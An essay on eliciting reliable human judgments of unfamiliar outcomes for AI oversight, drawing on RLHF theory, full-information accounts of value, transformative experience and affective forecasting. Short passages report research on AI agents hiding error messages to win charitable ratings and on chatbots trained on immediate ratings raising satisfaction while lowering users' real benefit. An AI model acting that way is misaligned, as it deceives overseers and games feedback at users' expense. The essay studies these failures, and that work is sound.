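# Eliciting reliable human judgments about outcomes evaluators cannot vividly imagine

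## What an evaluator does when judging an outcome from a written description

Developers of AI systems rely on evaluators, people who judge how good or bad a system's output, plan or resulting outcome is. Sometimes the evaluator can examine the thing being judged directly, as with a summary of a news article. Sometimes it is a state of the world that does not exist yet, and the evaluator has to judge it from a text, called an outcome description. An unfamiliar outcome is one unlike anything the evaluator has lived through or seen closely. Psychologists, economists and philosophers studied parts of the evaluator's task long before chatbots existed, usually under other names, such as predicting one's own feelings or putting a price on a clean river.

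### Why the ratings matter

Many developers train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two outputs and pick the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the developer then trains the AI system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe the usual mathematical assumption that a rater prefers A to B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B)))), where G is how good each option is by the rater's own standards and β is how sensitive the rater's choice is to the difference. If the options are equally good, the rater is equally likely to pick either, and if one is much better, the rater almost always picks it. Given unlimited comparisons of things the rater sees in full, the picks determine G up to an added constant, which is enough for training.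 This all assumes that the rater can tell how good A and B are, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists among the method's strong assumptions.

Raters often cannot judge what they read. For example, a person reading a long program may have no idea whether it will run. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided. According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, these methods aim to reduce hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. A rater might get help from an AI assistant, or might judge a debate in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers, but a human still gives the final verdict.

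*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) makes the case for studying the person who gives that verdict. It starts from the premise that human values are too complex to write down as rules. The practical alternative is to ask people many questions about which actions or outcomes are better, and to train a model on the answers. If people answered reliably and accurately, only technical uncertainties would remain. Irving and Askell give four reasons why people don't: they have cognitive and ethical biases; they lack specialist knowledge, of medicine or law for instance; some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, take more thinking than a person can do; and some answers depend on how a particular community works. Machine learning research alone will not reveal how much damage each of these does, because that depends on people. Irving and Askell therefore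 proposed experiments with humans in every role. Humans had to play the AI's role too, because models in 2019 could not yet argue in ordinary language. Models now can, but this doesn't affect the argument for studying judges.

Judging outcomes from descriptions gets harder as AI systems improve. Irving and Askell expected people to give advanced systems more consequential work, including public policy, and to get back plausible-sounding answers with errors that are hard to spot. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the current work of overseeing an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own. The overseer has to check the agent's accuracy, judge whether each step is appropriate and foresee the consequences, while the agent generates material faster than anyone can review it. A system that can search far more plans than a human planner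 would consider will presumably also find some that nobody has tried, and raters will have no memories of such plans to draw on.

### A town with shared memories

The following outcome description is invented. Suppose an AI system advising a regional government attached it to a plan, and an evaluator must rate the outcome from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good).

> Two years after the programme began, all 4,000 residents of the town have the implant. Each morning, residents can recall what the people in neighbouring homes experienced and felt the day before, as clearly as they recall their own day. They can switch this recall off at any time. Reported loneliness has fallen by half and burglary has almost stopped. Nine in ten residents say they would not go back.

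Survey researchers have a standard account of how people answer questions. Tourangeau's version has four stages: comprehension, recall, judgement, and matching the judgement to an option on the form. *How do older adults receiving aged care services understand and respond to the EQ-5D-5L?* uses this version to study people in residential care who thought aloud while answering a health questionnaire. *Best practice versus actual practice*, an audit of surveys in medical education, points out that error can enter at every stage.

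But the account assumes that people have something to recall, as a care-home resident does when asked about yesterday's pain. Nobody can remember the town. For an unfamiliar outcome, the middle of the account needs replacing, and the evaluator has five steps to carry out: reading the text, filling in what it omits, foreseeing what follows, imagining what it would be like, and turning all this into a rating. Evaluators surely move back and forth among these steps, but we separate them because any one can fail while the others go well.

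An evaluator can misread the description. One who skims the second sentence might wrongly conclude that residents can look up what their neighbours did, as if the town had pooled its camera footage. The evaluator's later conclusions, however sensible, would then apply to a different town from the one described. Conscientious people make this kind of mistake too. In an informal trial that Irving and Askell report, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, with one of them assigned to lie. The layperson judging the debate misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest expert did not correct the misunderstanding because they could not see what the judge was thinking.

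A more careful evaluator will notice that residents can switch off their recall of other people, but that the text doesn't specify whether they can keep their own day to themselves. The evaluator assumes they can, since any decent programme would allow it, and rates the town on that assumption. Lang and colleagues model this step formally. Their rater forms a belief about what happened from what was visible, and compares averages of G over that belief instead of G itself. In their example, an agent that installs software can hide error messages. A user who sees no error cannot tell whether the agent left the machine alone or botched the installation and hid the evidence. If the user guesses charitably, training rewards the hiding. Different people also fill the same gap differently. Bishop and Boyle (2018), in *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation*, a paper on how economists value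 things that have no market price, observe that when a description is confusing, respondents make their own assumptions about what they are valuing and their answers vary more.

Suppose the evaluator correctly infers that nobody can withhold a day. The evaluator could still miss that residents might stop confiding in friends, because their secrets would reach the whole street by morning, or that the houses on either side of the mayor might become very expensive. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that the usefulness of an AI system's output often depends on what happens once people act on it, so a rater who scores it immediately is making a forecast. They used a language model to simulate shoppers taking advice from a chatbot. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose, but the benefit to the shopper, measured by whether the purchase met the shopper's requirement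 and at what price, fell below zero.

An evaluator given a correct forecast of everything the residents do must still imagine what it is like to wake up with a neighbour's memories of Tuesday. The evaluator may picture the embarrassment of the first morning but not the seven-hundredth, when the neighbour's commute may be about as interesting as one's own. Overestimating how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings is known in psychology as the impact bias. The evaluator may instead think of something more familiar, such as reading someone's diary, and carry over the guilt of doing that. The taxonomy by Szpunar and colleagues, summarised in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Understanding the Psychological Impact of Different Grammaticalizations of the Future*, distinguishes simulation, which means constructing a full mental representation of a future, from prediction, which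 means estimating how likely an event is. For example, a demographer could forecast the town's birth rate precisely without being able to picture daily life there.

Finally, the evaluator has to turn their view into a rating. They think the town is a real gain for lonely people and a serious loss for anyone with something to hide, but they must express both on a single scale from 1 to 7. A 4 could mean that the gain and the loss cancel out, that the evaluator gave up, or that the town looked mild because the previous item in the batch described a famine. The care-home study has a code for the simplest failure of this sort, in which a person's spoken answer does not match the box they tick.

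### Missing expertise, observation and imagination

The remedy for a bad rating depends on what the evaluator lacked. An evaluator who doesn't know whether ten years with an implant damages sleep lacks expertise, which a neurologist could supply. One who doesn't know how many families left a town within two years lacks observation, which the town's records could supply. An evaluator lacks imagination if, even with the neurologist's answer and complete records, they still cannot tell what it is like to live with these outcomes or how much that experience should count.

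AI researchers have written mostly about evaluators' expertise and what they can observe. Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, class people's partial view of the world as a tractable problem and their inability to evaluate difficult tasks as a fundamental one. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how an agent behaves could give correct feedback without observing anything. Irving and Askell don't mention imagination in their four reasons, although one could stretch "limited cognitive capacity" to cover it.

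There does seem to be a boundary between missing imagination and missing observation, but it is blurred, because what the mornings are like is a fact about the residents, and nine in ten of them have in effect reported it. Their report helps, but the evaluator still has to decide how much weight to give it. The residents each wake up remembering their neighbours' contentment, so they are hardly 4,000 independent witnesses. It is hard to see how anyone could discount their testimony by the right amount without some idea of what such a life is like.

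### Checking a judgment without an answer key

A judgment is reliable if it stays the same when only irrelevant things change, such as the day or the wording. It is valid if it tracks what it is meant to measure, which here is how good the outcome would be. Bishop and Boyle identify reliability with variance and validity with bias, and illustrate them with an archer, who is reliable if the arrows land close together and valid if they cluster around the bull's eye.

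Their field also lacks an observable target to check judgments against. The value of a cleaner river to someone is the sum that would leave that person exactly indifferent, and nobody can observe indifference. Nobody can look up the true value of the town either. Irving and Askell remark that if a separate source of truth existed, developers would train on it directly. The evidence therefore has to be indirect, and five checks can supply some of it.

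| Check | Applied to the town | What a sound judgment does |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Ask for the rating again two weeks later | Stays put |
| Reword it | Write that half the earlier loneliness remains, not that it has fallen by half | Stays put |
| Change the size of the outcome | Make it a hundred such towns | Moves further from neutral |
| Compare with people who have experienced something similar | Ask members of a closed religious community who share almost everything | Lands near theirs, or differs for a reason the evaluator can give |
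| Compare with a later judgment | Ask again once the evaluator has seen more of the consequences, real or simulated | Lands near the later one |

Repeating the question is the easiest of these, but few people who collect moral judgments for AI do it. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They repeated the same few pairs in as many as ten sessions over two weeks, swapping the patients' positions to make the repeats harder to notice. On pairs that almost everyone agreed about, participants gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. On controversial pairs they departed from it roughly 10 to 18% of the time, and in the larger study only 5 of 52 participants gave the same answer every time to every repeated pair. Those patients differed in familiar ways, such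 as years of life gained or time on a waiting list, and there is no obvious reason to expect steadier answers about the town.

Even consistent ratings would not prove much about their accuracy. A rating can be written as r = v + b + e, where v is how good the outcome would be, b is an error that recurs every time, and e is an error that varies by chance. If an evaluator rates the same outcome twice, the difference is r₁ − r₂ = e₁ − e₂, because v and b cancel. A perfect retest therefore shows that e is small but gives no information about b. Averaging over many evaluators has the same defect, since it shrinks e but not the part of b they share.

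As a baseline for their analysis, Boerstler and colleagues programmed an artificial decision-maker that favours the patient with more child dependents, then the one who drank less, then the one with fewer crimes, and considers years of life gained only if everything else is equal. Its choices are always consistent, but it would give the kidney to a patient who has one child and would gain nothing from the transplant over a childless patient who would gain twenty years. The evaluator who mistook the town for pooled camera footage can likewise rate it 2 every fortnight for a year and still be misreading the description.

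The check can also mislead in the other direction, because some of the instability came from close calls rather than carelessness. Participants were less consistent when the two patients scored nearly level on the participants' own apparent priorities, and they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. Bishop and Boyle also warn that people may copy their earlier answer after a short gap, and that circumstances may change during a long one. A Spanish survey on the harm from an oil spill produced a significantly higher value in 2006 than in 2009, which the researchers attributed to the recession.

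Rewording a description or changing the size of the outcome catches some errors that repeating the question misses. One is scope insensitivity, the tendency to value outcomes nearly the same even when they differ greatly in size. Both checks still depend on the evaluator's existing picture of the outcome, so someone with a mistaken idea of an outcome for one town can pass by valuing the outcome for a hundred towns at a hundred times as much.

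Only the two comparisons bring in outside evidence, and its strength depends on whether the other judgment is accepted as more accurate. If neither judgment has a better claim to accuracy, their agreement is what Bishop and Boyle call convergent validity, which is weak evidence because both could be biased in the same direction. If one is already widely accepted as more accurate, it can serve as a criterion for the other. Members of a religious community know a good deal about living without much privacy, but they have never remembered someone else's day. Someone who had lived in the town could give a later judgment, but some of their memories would be their neighbours'.

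## Whether a fully informed judge is possible

A judgment made with more knowledge seems to deserve more trust than an evaluator's own. Philosophers have taken this idea to its limit in full-information accounts of value. On these accounts, what is good for a person is whatever they would want if they knew every relevant fact and vividly grasped what each option would be like. If these accounts are correct, the right rating for the town with shared memories is the one the evaluator would give with complete information, and an evaluator with one paragraph of text is trying to guess it. But several philosophers doubt that anybody could be so well informed, even in principle.

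### Brandt, Railton and Yudkowsky

The simplest related account holds that something is good for a person if they desire it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how philosophers have had to amend it. People want drugs whose long-term effects they don't know about, so the desire must be informed. The person must also be able to understand the information. They must have experienced the options too, because a viewer can't learn from descriptions of two films how each would affect them. Finally, they must reason well about how to get what they want.

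Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), comes closest to something a person could try. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which means going over the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly, at the times when they bear on the desire. If an evaluator dislikes the town because it reminds them of a film about mind control, Brandt would have them dwell repeatedly on what the implant does and doesn't do, and see whether the dislike fades.

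Peter Railton's 1986 version accounts for the different needs of informed and uninformed people. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), an essay applying this literature to AI, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up the session times. A fully informed version of that person would already know the times, so they would not want to look them up. Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want the actual self to want. The informed self becomes an adviser, whose advice has to suit someone who lacks the adviser's knowledge and tastes.

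Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed the version meant for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should instead act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had matured together. It should do so only to the extent that these wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, gives the example that nearly all such people might want not to be turned into paperclips but might still disagree about pizza toppings.

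Yudkowsky expected some extrapolations to go badly and named three ways this could happen. "Spread" means the result is unpredictable, as when one plausible course of learning leads Fred to love the town and another to hate it. "Muddle" means a person contradicts themselves, as when Fred would miss his privacy in the town but resent his isolation outside it. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the point about the diamond at once, but he might need years of education to understand another conclusion and might find a third incomprehensible.

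Railton's account is a theory of what it is for something to be good for a person, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* points out that Yudkowsky's proposal has the more modest aim of letting an AI find out, accurately enough to be useful, what people value. Some objections that would defeat a definition therefore don't defeat the proposal. Evaluators similarly need to know whether more information would bring them closer to a sound rating, but they don't have to reach one.

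### The same facts in different forms

David Velleman's 1988 objection to Brandt starts from the observation that people have to learn facts in some form. An evaluator could learn about mornings in the town from statistics, a resident's diary or a film. All three could be accurate and still leave the evaluator wanting different things. Requiring the facts to be represented vividly doesn't settle which form to use, because a diary and a film can both be vivid. So if what is good for someone is what they would want after exposure to the facts, and that depends on a form the facts don't determine, there may be no single answer to what is good for them.

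In a related argument, quoted in Campbell's *Phenomenal Well-Being* (2006), Velleman points out that nobody can know everything, so a person who did would need a considerably altered mind, and many different alterations would make this possible. For example, the evaluator could have an enormous memory, or emotions dulled enough to take in 4,000 lives without breaking down. These two judges might well rate the town differently, and "what the evaluator would think if fully informed" doesn't determine which of them to consult. The possible procedures also vary widely. *On the limits of idealized values* lists full information, vivid imaginative acquaintance, the end point of a long process of reflection, negotiation between representatives of different perspectives, and the removal of biases.

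Don Loeb argued in 1995 that how often people go over something affects how they react to it, and that repetition can leave them bored, bitter or indifferent. An evaluator who considers the fall in burglary for the fortieth time may have stopped caring about it, and it is hard to say whether the first reaction or the fortieth is the informed one. According to *Against utilitarianism*, an online reconstruction of the debate, Loeb also considered limiting the relevant facts to the science of the person's own day, but found that this made what is good for someone depend implausibly on when they live. If neurologists discover in fifty years that the implant damages sleep, it was presumably bad for the residents even before the discovery.

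The best reply I know of to these worries is that some presentations inform a judge better than others. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, compares informing a judge to carefully testing which ice cream someone likes best. The experimenters can cleanse the taster's palate between flavours and vary the order, because this gives the taster a more accurate impression of each flavour. They can choose these procedures without knowing which flavour will win. Similarly, one can reject a lurid film of somebody's first morning with the implant as a poor guide to an ordinary morning two years later, whatever verdict viewers reach.

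Sobel was answering David Enoch, who had asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should care about informed desires in particular. Enoch argued that people put fresh batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If it did, whatever the watch read would be correct. Sobel replied that the independent fact here is what the option would be like. Someone who wants an option because of a false picture of it in a sense wants something else, much as the evaluator who pictured pooled camera footage was rating another town.

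However, even an accurate description requires choosing what to include. Over two years, 4,000 residents live through nearly three million mornings, and an evaluator can watch or read about only a selection of them. That selection can be accurate in every detail and still over-represent eventful days.

### Living every life before judging

Sobel had himself attacked full-information accounts in 1994. His two main premises were that some lives can only be evaluated by someone who has experienced them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another as its owner would. In Sobel's example, someone who tries to sample all their possible first kisses can have only one of them as a first kiss. In Campbell's, a judge who lives through many possible lives that all include 1963 will be shocked only once by the news of Kennedy's assassination.

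The judge could instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objected that remembering a life is unlike living it, particularly after many other lives have changed one's outlook, and that recovering so many memories might drive the judge insane. The judge might also see the actual person as we might see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. That verdict would reflect the gap between the judge and the person rather than how bad the person's life is. And since a person's outlook changes with age, starting the process at each different moment would produce a different informed judge, with no obvious way to choose among them.

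Connie Rosati's version of the problem concerns character. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article of that year, contrasts choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but each of these lives requires a certain sort of person to appreciate it. A judge who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no settled personality on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such a judge is very hard to imagine, which is weaker than showing that one is impossible.

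The town makes the problem worse. A judge who has lived many lives and recovered the memories of them remembers days that belonged to different people, or at least to very different versions of one person. This judge is more like a resident with the implant than anyone else one could ask, so it would not be surprising if the judge liked the town.

Campbell defends the possibility of a fully informed judge by simplifying the task to ranking lives by how satisfying they feel from the inside. The judge compares two lives at a time and repeats the comparison as often as necessary. A life scores two points for each comparison it wins and one for each that is too close to call. Suppose the judge cannot separate X from Y, or Y from Z, but is sure that X beats Z. Then X scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1, so the close calls do not prevent a ranking. Campbell expects different judges to agree, because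 how satisfying a life feels is a fact about that life, which the judge only has to detect. The judge does not need to live two lives at once to compare them, just as nobody needs to taste chocolate and strawberry at the same time to compare those.

This seems a good answer to the narrower question of which life feels better. Campbell grants that the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and that an informed judge might not want them to lead it. An evaluator could use the ranking to establish that life in the town feels better than life outside it, but not to decide whether the mayor ought to be able to keep a secret, or how many points on a seven-point scale the difference is worth.

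*Against utilitarianism* suggests rejecting a premise that Sobel's argument needs, that the judge must never err. People already compare lives imperfectly, and an imperfect judge can still be a better one. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes such a judge, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. Its members are simulated versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, who vote and trade. No member has to live more than one life, which avoids the memory problems. But no member has experienced the alternatives either, and somebody has to allocate the seats. A parliament judging the town might include a version of the evaluator who has had the implant for two years, one who had it removed after a month and one who never had it. If the first gets most of the seats, preferences shaped by the implant will in effect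 decide the verdict on it.

A more radical reply is that the judge doesn't need to live the lives at all. According to the same reconstruction, Anton Tupa argued in a 2006 thesis that a judge could assess a life from facts about it, and could not see how knowing what something is like is "evaluative in any important sense". A commenter on the essay about ideal advisers similarly argues that if the judge has to feel a heroin addict's craving as the addict does, the craving becomes a reason to supply heroin, which is surely the wrong result. The commenter would instead have the judge predict the craving accurately and assess it by the values the person holds now.

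### Whether the informed self has any authority

In her other objection, Rosati grants that the informed judge could exist but asks why the actual person should listen. She holds that something good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. But the judge may need emotional capacities that the person lacks. In Norlin's summary, a tactless person's judge has to empathise with that person's friends to grasp how much discomfort the tactlessness causes. The tactless person may be no more moved by this judge's wishes than someone who hates chocolate would be by the wishes of an imaginary self obsessed with it.

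Learning also changes what people want to know and do. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life would eventually go blank. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. It isn't obvious that the computer scientist's wishes represent the hunter-gatherer's, even if one developed into the other.

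Shemmer adds a difficulty about the adviser's motives. Suppose the informed self has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. It is unclear why the actual self should follow that adviser's advice. Stipulating that the adviser is benevolent would make the account circular, because benevolence means wanting to promote the other person's well-being, which the account was supposed to define.

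Defenders have answers to some of these objections. Sobel observes that people happily ask locals which restaurants are good, and don't feel alienated from an ice cream flavour just because they haven't yet discovered that they would like it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argues that a person's ideals are part of what motivates them, so an adviser can appeal to the person they hope to become. Rosati also allows that the adviser need not be the same person as the one being advised in the ordinary sense, as long as the adviser addresses the concerns that made that person want a better-informed view.

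These replies work best when the adviser can explain the advice. An informed self who reports that loneliness did more damage than the evaluator realised gives a reason the evaluator can check and weigh, whereas one who says only that the evaluator would understand after a year with the implant does not. Yudkowsky's proposal for AI is similarly cautious. It gives a distant or unpredictable extrapolation much less weight when it favours doing something specific than when it warns against something, and it has the AI stop and call a programmer if the extrapolation becomes too chaotic. For the town, if the evaluator could not understand the informed self's reaction, enthusiasm would be weak grounds for building it and horror would be fairly strong grounds for waiting. But waiting would also prolong people's loneliness, a drawback that Yudkowsky's examples do not bring out.

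### Paul's argument from transformative experience

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) asks for much less than a judge who knows everything, and argues that even this is out of reach. Paul draws on a thought experiment that Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary is a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, it seems that she learns what red is like. Paul's point is that before she leaves the room, Mary cannot know how much seeing red will be worth to her. Having a first child, Paul argues, puts prospective parents in Mary's position. The argument runs as follows:

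1. A person can choose rationally between outcomes only if they can assign values to them.
2. To assign a value to a new kind of experience, a person must know what it is like.
3. Only having the experience gives a person that knowledge.
4. So nobody can assign a value to a new kind of experience beforehand, or choose it rationally on that basis.

Some experiences also change what people care about. In Paul's best-known example, a person can choose to become a vampire, and friends who have already done so recommend it. Their recommendation is hard to use because becoming vampires may have given them a taste for being vampires. A similar problem affects the answers of the nine in ten residents who say they would not go back.

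Richard Pettigrew's reply, in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015), addresses the requirement to assign values. Decision theorists already let people be uncertain about the world, and Pettigrew argues that people can also be uncertain about their own utilities, the numbers that measure how much outcomes are worth to them. If an experience might have any of several values vᵢ, each with probability pᵢ, its expected value is the sum of pᵢ × vᵢ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator considering the implant for themselves sets their present life at 0, and thinks there is a 70% chance that life in the town would be worth 4 to them and a 30% chance that it would be worth −8. The expected value of life in the town is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 8 = 0.4, slightly higher than the value of their present life.

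This shows that someone can choose rationally without knowing what an outcome is like, but the difficulty is now in setting the probabilities and utilities. If the chance of the bad result is 40% instead of 30%, the expected value falls to −0.8, and it turns negative once that chance exceeds one in three. Paul can fairly ask how a person who cannot imagine the experience knows that the possible values run from −8 to 4 rather than from −80 to 40. Pettigrew's method also needs a supplement when the experience changes a person's values, because the person must then decide whether to use the utilities of the earlier self, the later self, or some combination.

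The claim that valuing an experience requires knowing what it is like seems too strong. People who have never been attacked by a shark can confidently reject the experience because they know it involves injury, terror and a good chance of death. Learning how it feels would not change their judgment. Similarly, someone who has never broken an arm or a spine can tell that breaking a spine is worse. But these people cannot value the experiences precisely, and precision matters when an outcome has large benefits and large costs, as the town does.

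The claim that only the experience gives the knowledge is plausible for Mary, who has never seen colour. Most unfamiliar outcomes have more in common with what evaluators have already experienced. An evaluator knows what it is like to remember yesterday and to be told a secret, and may have shared a bedroom with a sibling. Each memory that a resident receives is of someone else's ordinary day, but remembering that day as vividly as one's own, and doing so every morning, has no precedent. Evaluators can therefore imagine part of the outcome by analogy, though they cannot tell from the analogy itself where it stops holding. They can learn more from testimony, if the people giving it have not changed so much that their satisfaction means something different. How far evaluators can rely on such surrogate reports is partly an empirical question.

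Another answer to Paul relies on affective forecasting. If researchers measure how people feel before and after a change, someone facing the same change can use the results instead of imagining it, and can replace the guesses in Pettigrew's calculation with frequencies. Forecasts from imagination alone are more doubtful, because psychologists have documented errors such as the impact bias. But measurement helps only after somebody has had the experience, and nobody has yet lived in the town. It also measures only how people feel, so a resident could report feeling cheerful every day and still have lost something they would once have minded losing.

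Paul's argument therefore seems to succeed against one way of judging an outcome, which is to imagine being in it and estimate how good it would be. People can still use evidence to judge outcomes they cannot imagine, though with wider margins of error.

### Judging for other people

In Paul's cases, people make decisions about their own lives based on what those lives would be like. An overseer of an AI system is usually judging outcomes for other people. The government official who reads the description of the town's outcome may never live there, and the 4,000 people who would live there will not all react as the official does. Even if the official could spend a year with the implant and remember it perfectly, they would learn only how one person found it.

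Relying on statistics and testimony is less of a concession in this role. A parent-to-be who consults only population averages may feel they have given up a decision that should be theirs, but a housing official who relies on a hunch about how tenants feel is doing the job badly. Judging for many people also raises questions about distribution that the single-person calculation leaves out. If the 70% and 30% in the earlier example are shares of residents instead of probabilities, 2,800 people gain 4 each and 1,200 lose 8 each. The average is still 0.4, but the official can now ask whether it is fair to impose that loss on 1,200 people, without needing to know what the mornings are like.

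An evaluator can assess many of the grounds for judging an outcome from outside, such as whether residents survive, can leave, had a say in the programme and share its costs fairly. The description omits most of this information. According to the description, all 4,000 residents have the implant, which could mean that everybody agreed or that those who refused had to move away. Up to 400 people might want to go back, and there is no indication that they can. An evaluator who learns that the government made the implant a condition of staying has strong grounds for a low rating that two blissful years would not remove.

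Experience becomes relevant again when the evaluator has to decide how much each of these things matters. People value privacy partly as a protection against blackmail, ridicule and officious neighbours, and an evaluator can ask whether those threats remain in the town. But people also value having a part of life that nobody else sees, and how bad it is to lose that depends on what the loss is like for them. Judging the benefit also depends on experience. Most evaluators have been lonely at some point and can appreciate a fall in loneliness, but perhaps not what it is like to have other people's memories for company.

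So the evaluator can settle part of the rating and should leave part of it open. Suppose they conclude that the town deserves at most a 2 if residents could not refuse the implant. If everyone chose it freely and can have it removed, the evaluator might rate the town anywhere from 3 to 6. The rating within that range depends on whether constant exposure becomes dull or slowly wears people down, which a fully informed judge would know.

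## How well people predict their feelings about future events

Judging whether constant exposure to the neighbours' memories would come to bore residents or wear them down partly means predicting how they would feel. Psychologists call predictions of future feelings affective forecasts, and they have tested how accurately people make them about their own lives. In a typical experiment, people predict how happy they will be if they get a bad exam grade or if their candidate wins an election, then report how happy they are after the event.

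The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) divides a forecast into the standard four parts: whether the feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant, which emotion it will be, how intense it will be and how long it will last. People are very good at predicting the first. For example, Wilson and Gilbert's *Affective Forecasting* (2005) notes that people know a root canal will be worse than a root beer. The errors that have received the most attention concern intensity and duration. But most of the events in these studies are clearly good or clearly bad, while the town with shared memories has both good and bad aspects. An evaluator who misjudges how intense the embarrassment or relief would be could therefore also misjudge whether life there is pleasant overall.

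### Absolute and relative accuracy

Absolute accuracy is how close forecasts come to the feelings people later report. Relative accuracy is whether higher forecasts go with stronger feelings. Researchers usually measure it with a correlation, which is 1 if the two rise together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose three people expect distress of 90, 70 and 50 out of 100 after failing an exam, and then feel 60, 40 and 20. Every forecast is 30 points too high, but the correlation is 1. If they had expected 30, 40 and 50 and then felt 50, 40 and 30, their average forecast would have been exactly right, but the correlation would have been −1 because those who expected more distress felt less.

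The kind of accuracy a judgment needs depends on its purpose. A rater choosing the better of two outcomes only has to rank them correctly, so exaggerating both by the same amount doesn't change the choice. A government deciding whether the implants are worth their cost also needs to know how large the benefit is.

In a 2012 meta-analysis, Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed the raw data from 16 studies with 1,074 participants and found that people did better on relative than on absolute accuracy. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, Gosling gives the example of an HIV clinic whose clients are generally less upset by a positive test than they expected. The clinic could still use their forecasts to decide who needs a counsellor most.

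However, the average correlation was only 0.28, so forecasts accounted for about 8% of the variation in later feelings. The correlation is also based on comparing people with one another, as the clinic would. A rater instead has to compare outcomes, and someone who correctly expects to be gloomier than other people may still have little idea which of two plans would make them gloomier.

### Why people overestimate

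The impact bias is the best-known error of absolute accuracy. In one study that Wilson and Gilbert describe, college students predicted how happy they would be a year after being randomly assigned to a desirable or undesirable dormitory. They expected the assignment to make a large difference on a seven-point happiness scale. A year later, the two groups were almost equally happy.

One cause of overestimates is focalism, which is attending to the event and neglecting everything else that will be going on. In a study from a paper published in 2000, college football fans overestimated how much their team's result would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. Having some fans fill in a diary of how they would spend the following days, including classes, meals and time with friends, made their forecasts more moderate, though still too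 extreme. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, later expressed the overestimates in that paper as effect sizes, which divide the gap between forecast and experience by the spread of the ratings. The effect size was 0.71 for two of the studies together and 1.10 for a third. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

An evaluator who reads a paragraph about implants is similarly likely to forget that the residents also have jobs and household repairs to think about. This neglect, called focalism, may distort an evaluator's predictions about the town less than predictions about a football game, because the implant presents residents with their neighbours' memories every morning, while a football result is easy to stop thinking about.

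People also overlook their capacity to adapt. Wilson and Gilbert call this immune neglect when the event is bad, by analogy with an immune system that protects mood. In a 1998 experiment, participants failed to get a desirable job. Ten minutes later, those rejected by a single interviewer were less upset than those rejected by a team, presumably because one interviewer is easier to dismiss. Participants had not foreseen this difference. Five of the six studies in the 1998 paper found that people overestimated their emotional reactions, with effect sizes from 0.46 to 1.06 by Levine and colleagues' calculation, and the sixth found essentially no overestimation (−0.10).

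Adaptation reduces pleasure too. Wilson and Gilbert describe it as a sequence in which people pay attention to a surprising event, react to it, explain it and then feel it less. In one experiment, students in a library unexpectedly received a dollar coin attached to a card. Five minutes later they were in a better mood if the card made it hard to tell why they had received the coin, although other students predicted the opposite. This matters for unfamiliar outcomes because an evaluator encounters them before anybody has explained them. The evaluator finds it extraordinary to remember a neighbour's breakfast, but the residents have had two years to get used to it.

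Adaptation can also depend on whether a choice is reversible. Wilson and Gilbert report that people are often happier with choices they cannot reverse, because they work harder to see the good in them, but they don't anticipate this and prefer to keep their options open. Residents might therefore be more content if they couldn't have the implant removed, though evaluators would presumably expect the opposite. This would complicate any attempt to judge the programme by how its residents feel.

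People also mispredict their feelings because they project their present state onto the future. Shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week, and people addicted to heroin who have just had a dose underestimate their future craving. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin model the prediction as a weighted average of how much the person will value something in the future state and how much they would value it in the present one. In a made-up example, if ice cream is worth 8 to a shopper when hungry and 2 when full, a full shopper who weights the two states equally will predict that it will be worth 5 when they are hungry.

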